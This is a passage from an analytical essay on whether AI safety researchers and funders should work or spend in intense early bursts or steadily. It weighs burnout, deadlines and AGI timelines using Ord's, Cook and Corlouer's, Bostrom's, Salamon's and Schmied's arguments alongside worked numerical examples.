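A much shorter burst can also lose more work than it adds. Three months at 1.3 times normal output add 0.075 units, about four weeks of ordinary work. If she then works at half output for six months, she loses 0.25 units, or three months of ordinary work. The burst is worthwhile only if each unit of extra work is worth more than 3.3 times a unit of the work she loses afterwards.

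A smooth discount rate will hardly ever produce such a difference, because work would have to lose about 97% of its value in a year. A fixed deadline can produce one. If a company will decide in three months whether to release a model, test results that arrive in month four may be worth very little. But the researcher has other tasks with later deadlines, and she will get less done on those during the slow months after the burst.

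Whether the burst is worthwhile depends mostly on how long recovery takes. If the researcher is back to normal after less than about eight weeks at half output, the three-month burst is worthwhile even when later work is just as valuable as work done now.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

All of these break-even points depend on the gain from extra hours. The table compares the 30% gain used so far with gains of 10% and 45%. The risk column assumes ten years of useful work, and the last column assumes a three-month burst and six months at half output.

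| Gain in output | Latest known deadline | Longest median wait, constant risk | Highest risk of leaving | Value of burst work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 7 months | 2.5% | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 11 months | 7.5% | 3.3 times |
| 45% | 2.9 years | 14 months | 11% | 2.2 times |

If the deadline is known and less than two years away, any gain, however small, justifies a burst. In the other columns, the result depends much more on the size of the gain. A 10% gain is a reasonable guess for a researcher whose work depends on ideas, and a one-in-forty chance of losing her for good is then enough to make the burst a mistake.

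Skill that grows with experience makes the burst harder to justify, because the years she gives up would have been her best. If output grows by about 10% a year, the latest known deadline falls only from 2.6 to 2.5 years, but the highest acceptable risk over ten years falls from 7.5% to 4.4%. She might learn faster during a burst, which would offset some of this if she stays.

Experience could matter far more if researchers end up directing AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two possibilities. In an additive model, total progress is the sum of people's research and AI's research, so people's earlier work hardly counts once AI does most of the research. In a multiplicative model, AI's useful output depends on how well people can direct and judge it, and the post supposes that skill built today could be worth ten times as much during crunch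 time.

On the original assumptions, a researcher with a known deadline in two and a half years should choose the burst, which produces 2.6 units, over the steady pace, which produces 2.5. If the final six months count ten times as much, the steady pace produces 7 units, while the burst still produces 2.6 because she has left by then. One commenter on the post doubted that human supervision would be the limiting factor for long and thought that better methods of overseeing AI would help more. That would lower the multiplier, but the steady pace produces more even with a multiplier of two.

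Replacing her makes the burst more worthwhile for the field. Suppose an equally good newcomer takes over the day she leaves and would not otherwise have done any useful safety work. The field then loses nothing when she leaves and keeps the extra 0.6 units, so it gains from the burst whatever the deadline, though she is still worse off. That gain disappears if filling the post and training the newcomer use up more than about seven months' work or, over ten years, if the newcomer is less than 92.5% as productive.

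A junior researcher is easier to replace than the person who supervises her. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so many people want to enter the field. It also reports that experienced researchers are scarce, research managers especially so. If a manager's departure costs each of four junior researchers a fifth of a year's output, that loss alone is 0.8 units, more than the burst could have gained.

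A burst can be much better than steady work when the work achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a set of safety tests takes 2.3 units of work and has to be ready in two years. At a steady pace, a researcher completes only 2.0 units in that time, which achieves nothing, while a burst gets the tests done. If she would otherwise have done ten years of useful work elsewhere and is certain to leave after the burst, the tests have to be worth more than ten years of ordinary work for the burst to pay. If the risk of leaving is 50%, they have to be worth more than six years.

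But the burst only makes this difference for projects that need between 2.0 and 2.6 units. She would finish smaller projects without it and fail at larger ones even with it. If the requirement is equally likely to be anything up to ten units, the chance that it falls in that range is 6%. So when the threshold is uncertain, the result is close to the original model, in which each extra bit of output adds a little to the chance of success.

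A sharp threshold is even less plausible for the whole field. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* expects that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. If so, extra work has diminishing returns, and a slight increase in the total would not bring a large gain.

A hiring bar is a threshold for one person. If an organisation will hire her only if she works 60 hours a week, her alternative to a burst is whatever work she would do elsewhere. Over ten years, the burst's 2.6 units exceed the value of that work if it is worth less than 0.26 units a year. Few people who come close to being hired as safety researchers have such poor alternatives.

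### Judgement and colleagues

The model has a single figure for output, so it leaves out the dead ends a tired researcher may pursue. Spending five and a half months of the burst on one would cancel the whole two-year gain. A wrong result that others build on could waste more work than she produced.

The calculation also leaves out her effect on the people around her. In *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager who likes working a lot says it is hard for a team to believe they should take time off when their manager never seems to. Suppose she has five colleagues who each have eight useful years ahead of them. If her example raises each one's risk of leaving now by 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.6 units, which equals the most her burst could have gained.

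## Whether a research field should work early, evenly or late

Unlike a single researcher, a field can recruit people, train them years before it needs them, save money, and change what most of its members work on. So it has to choose both how hard people should work and which work they should do first.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should put more of the next decade's effort into making later work better and more plentiful. More of the research on specific risks could then come in the following decades.

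### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people can aim their work better once a threat is close. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. She did nothing foolish, but she would have known more if she had done the work later.

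Other effects favour starting early. One is course setting, which means checking whether a field is heading the wrong way and correcting it. If a field is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds people with the wrong training. Another is self-improvement, by which Ord means lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. He thinks it particularly important to make a movement less likely to collapse.

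An hour spent on growth now can produce more than an hour of work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest.

Serial depth also favours an early start, though Ord doubted this effect more than the others. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, and he didn't know whether the benefit of a longer lead outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

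He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now. These are rough judgements, not estimates from data. If both are compared with later research, an hour of early recruitment would do a hundred times as much good as an hour of early research.

The early work Ord favours builds up influence, money and committed people, which stay useful whichever problem turns out to matter. A burst of unsustainable effort tends to use them up. If he is right, these resources are worth the most when a field has 30 years left and specific research is worth the least, so the field loses by exhausting its members to finish that research sooner.

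### What changes with less time

Twelve years ago, Ord estimated that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so even by his estimate it is now only about 13 to 23 years away. The table shows how much less some of the effects he described matter if a field has 5 years left instead of 30.

The first row spreads Ord's factor of ten evenly over 30 years, so research gains about 8% in value with each year of waiting. The other rows use illustrative figures: a field that grows by 20% a year, a year of full-time training that raises someone's output by 20%, and a change of direction that makes the whole field 10% more productive.

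| Effect | 30 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research at the end relative to research now | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| Growth of the field | 237-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Net result of a year's training | gains 4.8 years of work | loses 0.2 years of work |
| Value of a change of direction | 3 years of the field's work | 6 months of the field's work |

No field could grow 237-fold without reaching the plateau Ord describes, but the comparison still holds. If five years are left, a researcher who starts now loses only about a third of the value her work would have had at the end. Recruitment is still worthwhile, though far less than it was. A year of training is worthwhile only if she has more than six years left to use it.

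Knowledge doesn't arrive evenly. Nobody could study today's language models in 2014 because nobody had built them, and researchers may have learnt more about which problems matter in the last few years than in the decade before. If the next few years bring as much new information, waiting could still be valuable on a short timeline.

Serial depth matters more as the deadline gets closer. Suppose a research programme needs four steps, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. With 30 years left, the work can start at any time in the next 26. With five years left, it has to start within a year, and with three years left it can't be finished unless people find a way to shorten the steps. Longer hours may shorten a step that consists of writing code, but not one that consists of waiting for a company to train a new model.

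Shorter timelines are therefore a good reason for a field to move people from recruitment and long training into research, but a much weaker reason for those researchers to work 60 hours a week.

### Research that helps a field grow

Ord accepted that some research has to come early. A field may need early research to find out whether a risk is credible, to earn enough academic respect to attract other scientists, or to keep donors and members interested. He valued such research mainly for its effect on the field's growth and direction.

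A commenter on his essay made a broader case for starting. A movement needs something to form around, and it attracts people who like what its members already do, whether that is interesting research or only talking about research. Trying something small also teaches things that planning can't, which is why many software developers build and test an early version before settling the whole design. A movement may also disband, or its members may lose interest, before the supposedly better time for research arrives.

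Most of this supports a modest amount of early research at a steady pace. A pilot project can show that an idea doesn't work, and running one doesn't require anyone to give up sleep. The movement might disband, which is a reason to use people's effort while it is available, but only if overwork isn't what makes them leave.

Another commenter pointed out that someone who works early does a larger share of all the safety work done by the deadline. Suppose AI might become dangerous in 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after year 20. If the danger comes in year 10, the early researcher is one of the few who did any. Someone replied that she would only be taking the easy problems and leaving harder ones to her successors, so the two effects should cancel out.

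Later researchers can solve the easy problems that earlier ones leave unsolved, but only if they arrive before AI becomes dangerous. If that happens in year 10, people who would have joined the field in year 20 will be too late. A field that is small now and likely to be large later should therefore do some research aimed at early deadlines.

### How to divide money over time

Ord described these effects in words. Cook and Corlouer tried to put numbers on a similar choice for money. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. The model tracks three quantities: money M, research R and influence I. If x is yearly spending on research, y is yearly spending on influence and a prime marks the rate of change, then with most of their default values filled in

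M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

Unspent money earns a return r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The starting value is high because donations to the effective altruism movement had been growing quickly. Research goes out of date at 3% a year and influence fades at 25%. The factor c falls over time because more groups compete to influence developers. The parameter α describes whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, and is zero by default.

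Research and influence together make up preparedness,

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where γ sets the relative importance of research and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at that moment, is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, so a little more preparedness helps a lot in the middle of the range but hardly at all near the bottom or top. The funder wants to maximise ∫ p(t)Q(t)e^(−δt) dt, where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and δ is a small discount rate for other disasters. Cook and Corlouer call this quantity utility, and it is roughly the overall chance of success.

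To find the best schedule, they used optimal control, a method for choosing a whole path over time instead of a single number. Along the best path, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder spends it on research or influence, or saves it. They searched for this path by computer and warn that the search doesn't always find it.

The exponent of 0.3 on research spending means that bursts produce much less research than steady spending. Without interest or decay, spending one unit a year for ten years produces ten units of research, while spending all ten in one year produces 10^0.3, or about two.

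### When the best schedule is fast and when it is steady

The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. The problem counts as easy if the chance of success would have been 25% had AGI arrived in 2022, medium if 10% and hard if 4%. The figures in brackets show how much more utility this gives than always spending 4% a year. Cook and Corlouer estimate that the community actually spends no more than 3% a year.

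| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The paper's rates for the hard cases vary slightly between passages, from 6% to 8% for 2040 and from 5% to 9% for 2050, so small differences between cells mean little.

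Harder problems call for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. This is partly because the chance of success, Q, rises with preparedness along an S-curve. The curve's slope is proportional to Q(1 − Q), so a little more preparedness helps about 6.5 times as much when Q is 50% as when it is 4%. A funder with decades left can invest the money and use the larger sum later to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with only a few years doesn't have time for that.

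If the funder can't reach the steep part, steady spending is best. On the flat part, each unit of preparedness adds about the same small amount to the chance of success, so there is no threshold to rush towards. A year's spending also has sharply diminishing returns, so the funder gets the most by spreading money over the years. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, even the best schedule is less than 2% better than spending 4% every year. Steady work could likewise be best for a field whose research is far from solving the problem.

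Cook and Corlouer also varied α. They found that early spending should rise both when research is highly parallel and when it is highly serial. The parallel case didn't surprise them, because existing results then make new ones cheaper. In the serial case, progress depends more and more on a few hard problems, and they left that case for later work.

The equation for research may explain this. With α = 0.5, doubling the field's total effort quadruples its research, so the funder benefits from building up a large stock quickly. With α = −0.5, doubling total effort raises research by only about 59%. The first results then take by far the least effort, and the funder gains less by saving for a large push later. But this is a narrower idea than Ord's serial depth. Nothing in the model has a minimum duration, so enough money could always buy ten years' worth of steps in one year.

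Influence can also justify haste. Even with a median date of 2050, Cook and Corlouer found cases where the funder should spend heavily at once, because research was a poor substitute for influence and influence was quickly fading or getting more expensive. A safety group might face a similar situation if a government is about to write its first AI law. But influence that fades by 25% a year halves in under three years, so a group that wears out its staff to gain it may have nobody left to maintain it.

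Uncertainty about the inputs makes the best schedule more even. In a simulation that drew nearly all of the inputs at random, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but these rates are far below 35% a year.

### The value of a warning

The model can include a fire alarm, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. With six months' warning and the ability to spend 10% of its money in that time, the funder gets 36% more utility than with no alarm. With a year's warning and the ability to spend 20%, it gets 56% more. The prospect of an alarm also raises spending beforehand, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. They guess that the alarm has the same effect as starting with more money, which would let the funder reach the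 steep part of the S-curve.

Such a warning would remove the main drawback of a burst of intense work in a field of human researchers. If they all knew that AGI would arrive in six months, none of them would need to save energy for safety work due in year three.

The figures of 36% and 56% are among the least reliable in the model. Phil Trammell, who has written about when patient donors should spend, thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes he considered large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit used to measure money.

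The unit used to measure spending can't really affect how much research the money buys, but it does in this model because the exponent on research spending falls from 0.3 before the alarm to 0.05 after it. At $400 million a year, a year's spending after the alarm produces 78% less research than before it if spending is measured in millions (400), but 26% more if it is measured in billions (0.4).

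Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error doesn't affect them, and that the effect at least goes in the intended direction when money is measured in millions of dollars. The first point holds for the table of spending rates but not for the gains from the alarm. Cook later called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results with a corrected approach.

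Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder. He thought that if nobody controls the whole budget, the problem is closer to a game, because donors respond to one another. Cook thought one funder was a good enough approximation because people in AI safety share a goal. Another commenter wondered whether there were enough good projects to absorb the extra money, a doubt that also applies to extra hours.

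Other assumptions give much lower spending rates. In a simpler model, a funder decides how much to spend only once a decade and also values any money left after AGI arrives. Even with a median AGI date ten years away, the funder's best rate is about 5% a year, compared with 25% to 35% in the 2030 column above.

The model's 40 or so inputs were rough and are now out of date. Cook wrote that he had given each at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". The starting fund of $4 billion came from estimates of donors' wealth that included $17 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The model is more useful for showing why a schedule should be fast or steady than for choosing a rate today.

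### Building capacity and then spending it

A second version of the model, closer to the question of human effort, replaces money with a stock of capacity made up of people, skills, knowledge and trust. The community can let this stock grow or use up some of it on direct work, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. Direct work goes out of date quickly, keeping only about 37% of its value after two years.

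If the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, the community should at first spend no more than about 3% of its capacity a year. If the median is 2030, it should spend 5% to 10%. In every case, maximum crunching begins only after the single most likely date for AGI.

The best time to crunch can come after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive, because capacity saved for later grows. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that he asked whether it refuted the model. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in the most likely year and a 4.5% chance in the next, and a unit of capacity saved for a year grows to 1.2 units. Using the unit in the most likely year gives 5 × 1 = 5, and using it a year later gives 4.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, so the community should wait. Once the yearly chance falls by a larger factor than capacity grows, for example from 3% to 2.4%, waiting gives only 2.88 instead of 3,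 so the community should crunch. This example leaves out diminishing returns and the value that direct work keeps for later years.

The most likely date for AGI can also be much earlier than the median. Cook used a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and then has a long tail, for AGI timelines. For one forecast with a median of 2039, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2060. A log-normal curve with roughly those values peaks in about 2027, so a community could start its most intense work years before the median and still start after the most likely date.

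This strategy leaves the community poorly prepared if AGI comes early. It also depends on capacity growing fast. If capacity grew by only 5% a year, the community would gain little by waiting and should crunch sooner. Cook and Corlouer's curve also assigns very little probability to AGI arriving in the first few years, and they write that a higher probability for those years would increase early crunching.

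In the simpler once-a-decade model, the case for waiting to spend labour on direct research can be extreme. Suppose the field has 1% of the capacity it will probably need, can increase that capacity by 20% a year and expects AGI around 2050. The model then implies that the field should spend all its labour on building capacity until 2050 and do no direct research. Nobody should take that literally, because capacity built without any research would include few good researchers.

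Being wrong about timelines in either direction does harm. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. Under his best guesses, a funder who switches from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one gains 40% in utility by changing schedule, while a funder who switches the other way gains 20%. But across all the cases he tried, the largest gains went to funders who had been wrongly confident in short timelines and faced a hard problem.

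If someone's confidence in short timelines moved by less than ten percentage points, changing the schedule gained little or nothing. A safety organisation therefore has little reason to change its working week each time a new model makes AGI look slightly closer. Cook still thought the community was spending and crunching too little, even for the later forecast. He also noted that crunching can build capacity by teaching people skills they will need near the end.

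### Money and people

Cook suggested that the capacity version suits individuals and teams better than the money version. Some of the reasoning carries over well. A field's skills and trust can grow, and using them up early leaves less for later. Sharply diminishing returns favour spreading work over time, whether the scarce resource is money or attention.

Other parts of the model do not apply to researchers. Unspent money earns interest, but a researcher can't save this year's hours, only her health and skills. Spending 35% of a fund doesn't make the other 65% less useful, while a year of overwork may leave everyone on a team worse at their job. And in the model all direct work uses up capacity, whereas people working at a steady pace often become more skilled over the year.

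The timing of a burst matters even more for a growing field than for one person. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, grows by 25% a year and faces a deadline at the end of year ten. If everyone produces 30% more during the first two years, the field gains 675 person-years of work. If a tenth of its members then leave and the rest keep growing at 25%, it loses about 3,100 person-years over the following eight years. The same burst in years nine and ten adds about 4,000 person-years, because the field is six times as large by then. Members who leave after this later burst do so after the deadline, so the field loses no work before it.

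If recruitment doesn't depend on how many people are already in the field, the loss falls to about 1,250 person-years, which is still more than the early burst gained.

An early burst could still be right if the deadline might come at the end of year two. If years two and ten are the only possible deadlines, then on the original figures the field should choose the early burst only if it is more than about 91% sure of year two. If each person-year counts five times as much before the early deadline because so few people are working then, the threshold falls to about 66%. A field that considers the two dates equally likely should save its burst for later under either assumption.

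### Whether safety work is worth most just before AGI

Growth aside, late work may be better because researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the ones that matter, and those systems may help with the research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) builds this idea into a model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They risk death from a dangerous launch, but they also die of illness and old age while waiting for medicine that a successful launch might bring.

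In his basic model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r. People face a yearly risk of death m₀ before a successful launch and a much smaller risk m₁ after it. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years.

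A critic pointed out that the risk at launch is then still 32%, and thought it would be better to wait a few decades until it was close to zero. The comment appears in a discussion headed *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”* (P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe). Someone who gives weight to future generations would also want to wait longer, because those generations lose everything if humanity dies out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider important factors he leaves out.

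Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate of safety progress change. Before AGI, progress is moderate because researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once an AGI system is ready but not yet released, they can test that system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He supposes that very fast progress lasts for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easier problems run out.

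Suppose, for example, that safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5% a year before AGI and by 50% in the first year after a system is ready. That one year then reduces the risk as much as thirteen and a half earlier years. These rates are invented, and nobody has yet studied an AGI to find out whether the risk would fall faster then. But if the difference is anything like this large, researchers should try to reach that year healthy and with their skills intact.

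Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. A safety researcher can accept his claims about the windfall without wanting AGI sooner, because his case for speed also depends on his concern for people who would die during a delay.

The windfall is available only if somebody pauses. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to pause, but he estimates that any current lead is a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, with more risk that it lasts too long or pushes the work elsewhere. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later. Researchers who exhaust themselves over a false alarm might likewise be less willing to respond to the next alarm.

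Even if late work is the most valuable, a field may not be able to do much more of it at short notice. Cook and Corlouer expected research spending after a fire alarm to have very low returns, because the useful work might happen only inside secure companies, with access limited to a few skilled people. In their model, doubling research spending after the alarm increases new research by less than 4%, while doubling the research that already exists when the alarm sounds increases it by 23%. These figures are also guesses, but they are plausible. A team that has already built and checked its tests can run them on the day it gets access to a new system, while a team that starts then may still be writing its tests when the pause ends.

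The length of the pause also limits what tired people can contribute. If a developer waits three months before release, a researcher who needs six months to recover from an earlier burst of overwork will miss the whole pause.

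## Whether a near deadline is enough to justify burnout

Anna Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* after various people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She agreed that AI might well kill everyone, perhaps soon, but she doubted that burning out helped most of them reduce the danger.

### What people can borrow from the future

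Salamon's first principle is that what a person can sensibly borrow from the future depends on how long the emergency lasts. Skipping sleep makes sense for a five-hour problem but not for a year-long one. How long the effects last depends on the resource. A missed night makes the next few days worse, credit card debt can take years to clear, and a friend who has done too many favours may not do another.

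Whether a two-year deadline is short therefore depends on what a researcher gives up to meet it. She could reasonably run down her savings over two years. But if she gives up sleep, she will spend nearly all of that time working in a worse state.

Salamon's second principle is that even a short deadline rarely justifies such borrowing unless people know how to solve the problem. She gives the example of someone who is sure to lose her home unless she makes her mortgage payments. That person may be right to work overlong hours at a job that leaves her stupid, because money will solve her problem. When people don't know how to solve the problem, Salamon thinks their general abilities are more likely to turn out useful than whatever they would get by sacrificing them.

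A commenter on the essay compared this to a programmer who has the wrong idea of how her program should work. Without a general method for addition, she can write one rule that 5 + 8 = 13 and another for the next sum, but she will never finish the list, however much overtime she works.

Suppose a team has a year and works in an unsustainable burst for the first six months. It does 7.8 months' worth of work in that time, but only five months' worth in the next six because people are tired. If the team was on the right research route from the start, it gains 0.8 months of work compared with a steady pace. If it was on the wrong route and finds the right one halfway through, only the second half's work counts, and it loses a month. On these made-up numbers, the team should choose the burst only if it is more than about 56% sure of its route.

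This example also shows the limit of the argument for keeping capacity in reserve, which holds only if there is time to learn where to use that capacity and then to use it. If no better route will turn up before the deadline, the rested team gains nothing by saving its energy and might as well have pushed hard on its best guess. That may well be the situation with three months left and no good ideas.

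Some readers thought Salamon overrated what people do with their free time. In the comments on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Ben Pace wrote that much of daily life, such as texting friends or watching videos, makes people happy for the moment or raises their status but builds no general capacity. Another commenter asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more good than an hour thinking about AI risk.

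These are fair objections to the idea that any hobby makes someone a better researcher. But giving up an hour of videos won't necessarily give her another hour of research, because watching them may have been how she rested. The objections also don't apply to sleep, exercise or learning a new branch of mathematics.

### Emergencies and wake-up calls

Danger can also have almost the opposite effect, which Salamon calls a wake-up call, mentioning a friend whose cancer had made it clearer what mattered in life. A researcher who takes AI risk as a wake-up call might drop obligations she never really chose, settle a conflict she has been avoiding, or swap research that feels predictable for research that could teach her something new. These changes increase her capacity, which treating AI as a short emergency would deplete.

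From outside, the two can look alike for a while, since both might quit a comfortable job and talk about AI all day. After a year or so, one has new skills and friends, while the other is too tired to read a textbook.

Some people may work as if in an emergency because they like emergencies. One reviewer of the essay admitted to being drawn to situations where every move is forced, as in a fire, because nobody has to weigh difficult trade-offs. AI safety has few forced moves, so a researcher with this temperament might commit to a single plan mainly for the relief of having one.

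Salamon thought that work on AI risk mostly lacked the kind of known route that could justify burnout. She wrote that even over five years, most people burning out on a particular path might contribute at least as much by building general capacities. These included trust in one another's words, practice at finishing projects in groups, engineering skill and deep scientific knowledge, and not all of them had to concern AI. She also wanted researchers to do the obvious alignment experiments, as long as the work did not wear them out. She found burnout easier to defend for a few people with unusually good plans, though she had doubts even about them.

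She also said that her conclusion depended more on the lack of a good map than on any view about timelines. Shorter timelines since 2022 therefore don't answer her argument unless researchers also have a better idea of what to do.

Salamon's evidence for the harm was thin. A number of people had told her that AI safety or effective altruism had cost them the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. When a reader asked how many, she could easily think of five who had said so unprompted, two of whom she thought had a better shot than most at reducing AI risk. She suspected the same of about 20 more, partly by guesswork. Another reader wondered whether such people would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on. Salamon replied that a bunch of people had told her they got worse after they began to worry about AI, and that she had too. That is some evidence that the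 worry caused the harm, but it comes from people she knew, and we can infer little from it about how common the problem is.

### The case for trying 60 hours

Buck Shlegeris asked Salamon how much burnout she thought was optimal, and suggested it might be a lot. He was thinking of people who meet a hiring bar only if they work 60 hours a week, and who can't know in advance whether they will cope with those hours.

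Suppose a researcher will spend ten years at the organisation if she copes, but will burn out after a year and leave the field if she doesn't. Count each year there as one unit of work, and each year of her alternative as half a unit. She should take the job if her chance of coping is above 44%. If her alternative is worth only 0.3 units a year, the threshold falls to 22%.

On that second figure, everyone with a 30% chance of coping should try, and seven in ten of them will burn out despite having made the better choice at the time. So a high rate of burnout doesn't prove that people in the field are deciding badly, which is the most important point in Shlegeris's favour. A steep discount rate strengthens his case further. If only the first year mattered, she should take the job however low her chance of coping, because she would do more in that year than elsewhere.

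But she can follow this argument without carrying on until she burns out. If she notices in time that she isn't coping and goes back to her alternative, she loses nothing by trying, so nearly all of the expected loss comes from staying too long. Nisan, a commenter, thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether one burns out, and suggested trying several jobs and teams, watching for habits that might lead to burnout, and getting more done per hour. Salamon thought a trial of 60-hour weeks could be sensible, especially for someone who finds the difficulty appealing. The sleep research weakens all this advice, because people in it were poor judges of their own decline.

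A researcher who has to work 60 hours a week to clear the hiring bar is, almost by definition, close to it, and so are the applicants just below her. If she would produce 1 unit a year and the organisation would otherwise give its only post to someone who produces 0.9, hiring her adds only 0.1. She might do more good elsewhere at 35 hours a week.

Shlegeris's argument works best for an organisation that hires everyone above a fixed standard and leaves posts empty when nobody meets it. A researcher who joins such an organisation adds one person's work, less the time her manager spends on her.

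### When Salamon would agree

In reply, Salamon described a world in which she would accept his conclusion. In that world, only one engineering project, such as Redwood's machine-learning experiments, could affect AI safety. A newcomer's work on it would matter for only a year or two, either because the decisive AI was that close or because many new people would soon join. She expected that people who worked obsessively for 60 hours a week would then produce more than people who stopped at 35. They might also feel saner, because someone who believed all this and still went home early might have to stop thinking about what was at stake. She still wanted people to take holidays, because she expected that without them they would work hard on stupid subtasks.

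She did not think she lived in that world. In 2022 she doubted that AI would transform everything within two years, and she was right. She also thought that a new engineer could become more productive over two years, which would roughly offset the falling value of labour as the field grew.

She was suspicious of a steep discount rate because of her own history. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, and this made cutting corners seem acceptable. Thirteen years later she still didn't think her part was negligible. Hers is one case, and a founder of a field usually stays important for longer than its hundredth engineer. But the mistake is easy to repeat, because each new cohort can believe that the next one will make it unnecessary.

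Salamon also denied that any one project accounted for most of what mattered. After a gathering of leading effective altruists, a friend of hers complained that the conversation amounted to asking which of 30 organisations people worked for, when everyone agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Taken literally, the joke implies that the 30 organisations have a combined chance of at most 3%. If the other 97% depends on things nobody has planned, a researcher who wears herself out for one of the 30 gives up her general ability to respond to those things in exchange for a very small share of the total.

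The projects that did exist lacked managers as well as staff. Hiring another researcher who barely meets the hiring standard takes up a manager's attention, so an organisation might do as well by not hiring that person and supervising the others better.

Salamon worried mainly about mistakes. She wrote that the field was still confused and needed people who notice when their work has stopped making sense and will backtrack even if it means losing face. She expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week, apart from brief sprints, than from people who average 60, but she had no data. The studies of working hours are consistent with the idea that tired people miss things, though none measured whether researchers abandon bad projects sooner when they work less.

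She admitted that being able to do unglamorous work on someone else's project is useful and not very common. For a team with a long list of agreed tests, finishing the list may matter more than the ability to question the whole plan.

Shlegeris replied that he agreed with a bunch of this and might explain later where he disagreed. The exchange ended without settling how much burnout is justified, though both accepted that the answer depends on what the work is and how long it will matter.

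### When hard work might do harm

Salamon's worry about judgement was mainly that people would waste their effort on a poor plan. In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied adds that AI safety work can make things worse, for example by speeding up AI progress, turning people against the cause or making a company look safer than it is. People who push hard towards a goal tend to interpret the evidence in its favour and have less room to question it. So, other things being equal, they should push less hard.

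He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thinks the odds that his actions do more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49. If that is right, judgement matters far more than output. Suppose good and bad outcomes are equally large. With a 51% chance of doing good, 100 units of work produce a net 2 units of good, and working 30% more raises this to 2.6. If the extra effort also lowers the chance of doing good to 50.5%, the net result falls to 1.3.

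At 80%, by contrast, the chance would have to fall by about seven percentage points before the extra work stopped being worthwhile. Schmied's argument is therefore strong for someone who lobbies on a law that could backfire, and much weaker for someone who checks whether a safety test catches flaws a colleague has planted in a model. He is sceptical of several of the harms he lists, and leaves open whether the arguments for trying harder outweigh his.

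A commenter objected that a field can reason well even if its members don't, just as a court can reach a sound verdict when each lawyer argues for only one side. Schmied replied that nobody gets direct feedback on how their work affects the long-term future, so bad ideas don't fail the way bad businesses do. He also suspected that the most influential people are among those who work hardest. If he is right, the people with the most influence on the field are also among those with the least time to reconsider their views.

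### Whether the field asks people for too little

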